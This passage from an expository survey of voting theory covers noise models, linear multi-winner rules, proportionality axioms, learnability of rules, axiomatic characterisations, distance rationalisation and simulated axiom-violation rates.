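Distance on the ballot may also be a poor measure of how firmly a voter holds an opinion. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* models noise by adding random terms from the Gumbel distribution to the values voters place on candidates. The chance that two candidates swap then depends on how differently the voter values them, not on how many others are between them. A voter who sees little difference between six candidates could easily rank their favourite last, and veto ties would break much sooner.

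The exponential growth of veto's requirement with the number of candidates, m, also depends on keeping φ fixed as candidates are added. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) shows that this makes the noise relatively weaker, because the expected number of swaps grows at most in proportion to m, while the number of pairs of candidates grows like m². At φ = 0.1, a voter's ranking is on average 0.53 swaps from the central ranking with six candidates and 2.1 with twenty. Completely random rankings would average 7.5 and 95 swaps, so the relative noise falls from 7 per cent to 2 per cent.

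Boehmer and colleagues favour a normalised model that keeps this percentage fixed. With m candidates, φ is then roughly 1 − h/m, where h depends on the relative noise. As candidates are added, φ rises towards 1, and φ^(m−2) approaches the constant e^(−h) instead of shrinking to zero. The probability that one of a voter's top two candidates finishes last still falls, but only in proportion to 1/m, so the number of voters needed to break the veto tie grows in proportion to m.

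The normalised model may not help much in practice when noise is low. With twenty candidates and a relative noise of 7 per cent, φ is about 0.27 and 1/φ^(m−2) is about 19 billion, compared with 10¹⁸ if φ is fixed at 0.1. At a relative noise of 50 per cent, 1/φ^(m−2) approaches only about 310 as the number of candidates grows. The normalised model therefore removes the exponential growth with the number of candidates, but for any fixed number of candidates, veto still becomes far slower than plurality as the noise gets weaker.

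To see which version fits real rankings, Boehmer and colleagues examined college football rankings, daily Spotify charts and stages of the Tour de France. In all three, relative disagreement stayed roughly constant as the number of items changed, as the normalised model predicts. For Spotify, the estimated φ was about 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 with 160. However, these data show how much different rankings of the same items disagree, whereas the smoothed model concerns how much a small shock changes one voter's ranking.

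Boehmer and colleagues also accept that a fixed φ may suit cases where the added items are worse than the existing ones, as could happen when an election gains several fringe candidates. If almost everyone ranks the newcomers at the bottom, the leading candidates end up further from last place, so noise is less likely to break a veto tie between them.

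## Committees, rankings and rules defined by distance

The rules so far choose one candidate, or several who tie. But a rule can assign any kind of outcome to the regions between its hyperplanes, such as a committee, a ranking or the set of committees that satisfy an axiom. Xia calls all such rules linear in *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting*.

### Filling several seats

Suppose voters approve any number of the m candidates, and k candidates will form a committee. Under a Thiele method, a ballot gives each committee points that depend only on how many of its members the voter approves. The committee with the most points wins. The first approved member is usually worth one point, and the methods differ in the value of the others. In multi-winner approval voting, each additional one is also worth one point. In proportional approval voting, the second is worth 1/2, the third 1/3 and so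 on. In the Chamberlin–Courant rule, additional approved members are worth nothing.

For example, suppose ten voters fill two seats from candidates a, b and c. Five approve a and b, one approves only a, and four approve only c.

| Committee | Approval voting | Proportional approval voting | Chamberlin–Courant |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 11 | 8.5 | 6 |
| a and c | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| b and c | 9 | 9 | 9 |

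If the second approved member is worth t points, the committee {a, b} beats {a, c} when

t × h({a, b}) + h({b}) > t × h({a, c}) + h({c}).

In the example, this means 5t > 4. Each pair of committees gives one such hyperplane. With ten candidates and five seats, there are 252 committees and therefore 31,626 pairs. Xia shows that rules whose points also depend on the length of the ballot are linear too. Methods that fill the seats one at a time with Thiele scores are also linear, for the same reason as rules that eliminate candidates in rounds.

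Phragmén's sequential rule is an exception. It gives all voters money at the same steady rate and charges one unit for each seat. As soon as the supporters of an unelected candidate have one unit between them, that candidate gets a seat and those supporters' balances fall to zero. Here two electorates choose the same two-member committee, but together they choose a different one:

| Approved candidates | Electorate 1 | Electorate 2 | Merged |
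|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 79 | 18 | 97 |
| a and b | 11 | 52 | 63 |
| c only | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Committee | a and c | a and c | a and b |

Candidate a always wins the first seat. Candidates b and c tie for the second when 1/(1 − h({c})) + 1/h({a, b}) = 1/h({c}), which is the equation of a curve. The straight line between two points on this curve passes through elections where b wins the second seat, so no finite set of hyperplanes can define the rule, as with the earlier rule that has a curved boundary. Xia conjectures that the method of equal shares, a newer rule in which voters also spend budgets, is non-linear as well.

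### Proportionality as a list of inequalities

Axioms for committees often protect minorities. Justified representation requires that if at least n/k voters approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves a member of the committee. A committee W therefore satisfies it exactly when, for every candidate x outside W, the share of voters who approve x but no member of W is below 1/k. In the example, the four voters who approve only c make up 0.4 of the electorate, which is less than 1/2, so {a, b} satisfies the axiom even though it leaves these voters unrepresented.

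The core is more demanding. A committee W is in the core if, for every set T of candidates, the share of voters who approve more members of T than of W is less than |T|/k. This is again one linear inequality for each T. Xia proves that five related axioms also have this form. One of them, extended justified representation, requires every group of at least ℓn/k voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates to include a voter who approves at least ℓ members of the committee.

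The hyperplanes of a rule and an axiom together divide the space into regions, and the rule either satisfies the axiom throughout a region or fails it throughout. Xia's method for finding exact rates therefore applies. In his model, each voter approves candidate i with probability pᵢ, independently of everything else. If k candidates have higher probabilities than all the rest, standard Thiele methods elect those k with probability exponentially close to one. If there is a tie for the last place among the top k, the chance that two different Thiele methods disagree doesn't vanish as the electorate grows. In both cases, the winning committees are in the core with probability exponentially close to one. When Xia wrote, researchers had proved that a core committee always exists for up to eight seats, but not for more.

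This result depends heavily on the model, because independent approvals rarely produce the united minorities that these axioms protect. If all candidates have the same approval probability p, every committee, even one drawn at random, is almost surely in the core in a large electorate. For justified representation, the reason is that the expected share of voters who approve a given outsider but none of the k members is p(1 − p)ᵏ. With five seats this is at most 6.7 per cent, while the axiom fails only if the share reaches 20 per cent.

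### Learning a rule from examples

Xia also asks how many examples a program needs to learn a rule, if each example consists of an election and the correct outcome. The number depends on the Natarajan dimension of the class of possible rules. This is the size of the largest set of elections for which we can name two different outcomes per election so that, whichever of the two we choose for each election, some rule in the class produces all the chosen outcomes. To keep its error rate below ε, the program needs roughly the dimension divided by ε examples, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes.

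For Thiele methods with k seats, the proofs give a dimension of k − 1 or k, regardless of the number of candidates, although the paper's summary table lists k − 2. For linear rules in general, the upper bound grows like 3 to the power of the number of hyperplanes, because the program must learn an outcome for every region.

Learning an axiom can be even harder. If every group of ballots may have its own threshold, the dimension is at least 601 million for five candidates. If we know the axiom and only need to learn a common multiplier for its thresholds, Xia's upper bound grows in proportion to m + k, but the dimension is at most one. Raising the multiplier can only add acceptable committees, so the outcomes at any two elections change in a fixed order and can't appear in all four combinations. A rule is easy to learn when it has few unknown weights, since flat boundaries alone leave far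 too many possibilities.

### From consistency to committee scores

Young's theorem derives positional scores from consistency, and researchers have extended its argument to committees. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) does this for rules that use ranked ballots to compare every pair of committees. For approval ballots, Martin Lackner and Piotr Skowron characterised scoring rules that rank all the committees. The proof of their extension to rules that output only the winning committees has a gap, because it doesn't show that the comparisons it constructs form a ranking.

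Dong and Lederer (2023), in *Refined Characterizations of Approval-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, avoid the gap by characterising two large families separately. They prove that a rule is a Thiele method exactly when it is anonymous, neutral, consistent and continuous and satisfies independence of losers. Continuity means that enough copies of one electorate can outweigh any other. Independence of losers means that a winning committee still wins if some voters withdraw their approval from candidates outside it.

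The proof extends the rule from vote counts to all lists of rational numbers, including negative ones. As in Young's theorem, consistency implies that the lists at which a committee W wins form a convex set, and a hyperplane separates this set from the one for any other committee W′. The hyperplane's normal vector has one entry for each possible ballot, and each entry measures how much that ballot helps W against W′.

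If W and W′ differ in only one member, neutrality and independence of losers imply that this entry depends only on how many members of each committee the ballot approves. The entry for a ballot that approves x members of W and x − 1 of W′ is then the value of a voter's xth approved member, and adding up these values gives the scores. For committees that differ in more members, the proof replaces one member at a time and shows that the normal vectors for these steps add up to a positive multiple of the normal vector for W and W′. Continuity excludes rules that use a second set of scores to break ties.

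Satisfaction approval voting, which splits each voter's single point among the approved candidates, fails independence of losers. Suppose there is one seat, two voters approve only a, and three approve b and c. Candidate a wins with 2 points to 1.5 each for b and c. If the three voters withdraw their approval from c, b has 3 points and a loses.

This rule belongs to Dong and Lederer's other family, in which each approved committee member gets a weight that depends on how many candidates the ballot approves. The family's distinctive axiom is choice set convexity, which requires that if the committees {a, b} and {c, d} both win, then {a, c} and every other mixture of the two also win. When there are at least two more candidates than seats, the only rules in both families are multi-winner approval voting and the rule that always declares all committees tied.

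Methods that fill seats one at a time with Thiele scores satisfy all the axioms in the Thiele theorem except consistency.

### When the outcome is a ranking

Kemeny's rule and positional scoring rules can both return a full ranking of the candidates. In *Bivariate scoring rules* (2024), Patrick Lederer places them in one class. A bivariate scoring rule has a weight for each pair of positions on a ballot, which measures how much it matters to a voter that their ℓth choice finishes above their kth choice. The rule picks the ranking whose agreements with the voters have the greatest total weight.

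Kemeny's rule gives every pair of positions the same weight. A positional rule with weights w₁, w₂ and so on gives the pair of positions ℓ and k the weight w_ℓ − w_k. The net support for x over y is then x's total score minus y's, so sorting the candidates by score orders every pair according to its net support.

In the nine-voter election, four voters have a>b>c, three have b>c>a and two have c>b>a. A voter's preference between two candidates has weight 1 if they are adjacent in that voter's ranking and weight t if they are first and third, so t = 1 gives Kemeny's rule and t = 2 gives the Borda count. Candidate b finishes first for every t from 1 to 2. The support for a over c is 4t, and the support for c over a is 3 + 2t, so a finishes above c when t is greater than 3/2. Kemeny's rule therefore returns b>c>a, and Borda returns b>a>c. For a fixed t, the total support for each possible ranking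 is linear in the vote shares, so any two rankings tie on a hyperplane.

Lederer's characterisation rests on consistency when electorates merge and on what happens when candidates withdraw. If b withdraws from the nine-voter election and we still take the scores from the original ballots, Borda keeps a above c, although five of the nine voters prefer c to a. Positional rules used in this way always keep the remaining candidates in the same order. Under Kemeny's rule, only candidates next to each other in the result are sure to keep their order. In the earlier cycle with 40, 35 and 25 voters, the rule returns a>b>c, but without b it puts c above a, because 60 of the 100 voters prefer c to a.

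Lederer calls this weaker requirement local agenda consistency. Together with anonymity, neutrality, continuity, consistency and faithfulness to a single voter, it characterises the whole class. Only the positional rules remain if the order must instead hold after every withdrawal, and only Kemeny's rule remains if the result must ignore unavailable candidates.

Other ranking rules fit the same geometry without being bivariate. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) studies a rule that minimises the sum of the squared swap distances between the ballots and the result. If two thirds of voters have a>b>c and the rest have c>b>a, Kemeny's rule returns the majority's ranking. The squared rule returns a tie between a>c>b and b>a>c, which are each one swap closer to the minority's ranking.

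*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) allows other functions of the distance. It proves that, under every such rule except Kemeny's, a voter in some profile can raise their utility from 1 to the maximum, m(m − 1)/2, by misreporting. For Kemeny's rule, it proves a slightly smaller lower bound on the greatest possible gain.

### The nearest uncontroversial election

We can also define a rule by listing elections whose outcome nobody would dispute and giving every other election the outcome of the nearest one on the list. Researchers call this distance rationalisation. The list and the measure of distance determine the rule:

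| Uncontroversial elections | Distance | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| All voters have the same first choice | Ballots changed | Plurality |
| All voters have the same first choice | Swaps of neighbours | Borda |
| All voters have the same ranking | Ballots changed | Most common ranking |
| All voters have the same ranking | Swaps of neighbours | Kemeny |
| There is a Condorcet winner | Swaps of neighbours | Dodgson |

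In the nine-voter election, for example, moving a to the top of every ballot takes ten swaps, compared with six for b and eleven for c. With three candidates and nine voters, a candidate's Borda score is 18 minus its number of swaps, so a scores 8, b scores 12 and c scores 7.

Hadjibeyli and Wilson show that a rule defined by distance is a hyperplane rule if it meets three conditions. First, each outcome r has a set of rankings such that an election is uncontroversial for r exactly when every voter's ranking is in the set. Second, the distance between two elections is calculated by raising the distances between individual ballots to a power p ≥ 1, adding them up and taking the pth root. Third, elections that are uncontroversial for different outcomes are a positive distance apart.

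The proof changes each ballot separately. If δ(π, r) is the distance from the ranking π to the nearest ranking in r's set, then the pth power of the distance from the election to outcome r is

n × (the sum over all rankings π of h(π) × δ(π, r)ᵖ).

A distance rule of this kind chooses the outcome that minimises the sum of the voters' distances from agreement with it, each raised to the power p. This sum is linear in the vote shares, so the vote shares at which two outcomes tie lie on a hyperplane. With p = 2 and swap distance, requiring agreement on the whole ranking gives the squared Kemeny rule. Requiring agreement only on the first choice gives, for three candidates, a positional rule with weights 4, 3 and 0.

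Dodgson's rule fails the first part of the condition, because whether someone is a Condorcet winner depends on all the ballots together. But a rule can fail the condition and still belong to the class, as Fishburn's version of Dodgson's rule with fractional swaps does. Hadjibeyli and Wilson doubt that having a Condorcet winner should count as agreement, because such elections can be arbitrarily close to a complete tie among all rankings.

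The power p must be finite. If the distance is instead the largest change to any single ballot, the result depends only on which rankings occur, not on the share of voters who submit each one. All rankings then tie when each has at least one supporter and agreement means that all voters submit the same ranking.

### Counting violations in simulated elections

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, measured how often committee rules violate 13 axioms. They simulated elections with 50 voters, five to seven candidates and every possible committee size, using 16 vote distributions and a mixture of them. Each combination had 25,000 test elections. They generated a ranking for each voter and used the top k candidates as that voter's approval ballot. A rule's axiom violation rate is the share of axiom-election pairs in which the rule's committee violates the axiom.

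They also trained neural networks to choose committees. For each training election, they found a committee with the fewest violations by exhaustive search, and the networks learned to predict that committee from the head-to-head results and the number of voters who ranked each candidate in each position.

| Rule | Five candidates | Seven candidates | Real elections, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
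| Learned rule | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.081 |
| Borda | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Proportional approval voting | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 0.164 | 0.195 | 0.136 |
| Lowest possible | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The learned rule has half Borda's violation rate in the simulations with five candidates. But on about 15 real elections from PrefLib, a network trained on the mixture has more than five times Borda's rate. The simulated averages are precise, but they apply only to the distributions that the researchers chose. With seven candidates, Caiata and colleagues also used a computer search to adjust Borda's weights, which lowered its rate for most committee sizes, for example from 0.030 to 0.025 for four seats. A rule with adjusted weights is much easier to explain to voters than a neural network.

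The average also depends on the choice of axioms. A committee that violates justified representation also violates its extended version and the core, so one failure counts three times. With five candidates, Borda's average of 0.012 includes a rate of 0.096 for the Condorcet axiom. This axiom applies when there is a committee whose members all beat every outsider head to head, and requires the rule to elect it. The single transferable vote violates this axiom much more often, at 0.298, but almost never violates the three axioms that protect groups of voters with similar rankings. Anyone who cares mainly about those groups could reasonably rank it above Borda. The approval-based rules are also at a disadvantage because they use only each voter's top k candidates, while Borda uses the whole ranking.

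The smoothed results of Flanigan and colleagues cover every starting profile, including ones a simulation is unlikely to draw, but they don't show how often elections come close to profiles where a rule fails. A simulation can estimate this frequency for a given distribution, even with only 50 voters. But a low average doesn't rule out a region of profiles where the rule almost always fails, and a rate at 50 voters doesn't show whether failures vanish in larger electorates.

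The theory may also cover the learned rule. If the network uses ReLU units, whose output is either zero or a linear function of their inputs, it has finitely many flat boundaries. It is then a hyperplane rule, and with enough noisy votes, small groups can rarely change its result. The simulations don't test this kind of stability, because Caiata and colleagues include only axioms they can check from one profile and its committee. Checking for manipulation or participation requires comparing results under different ballots.
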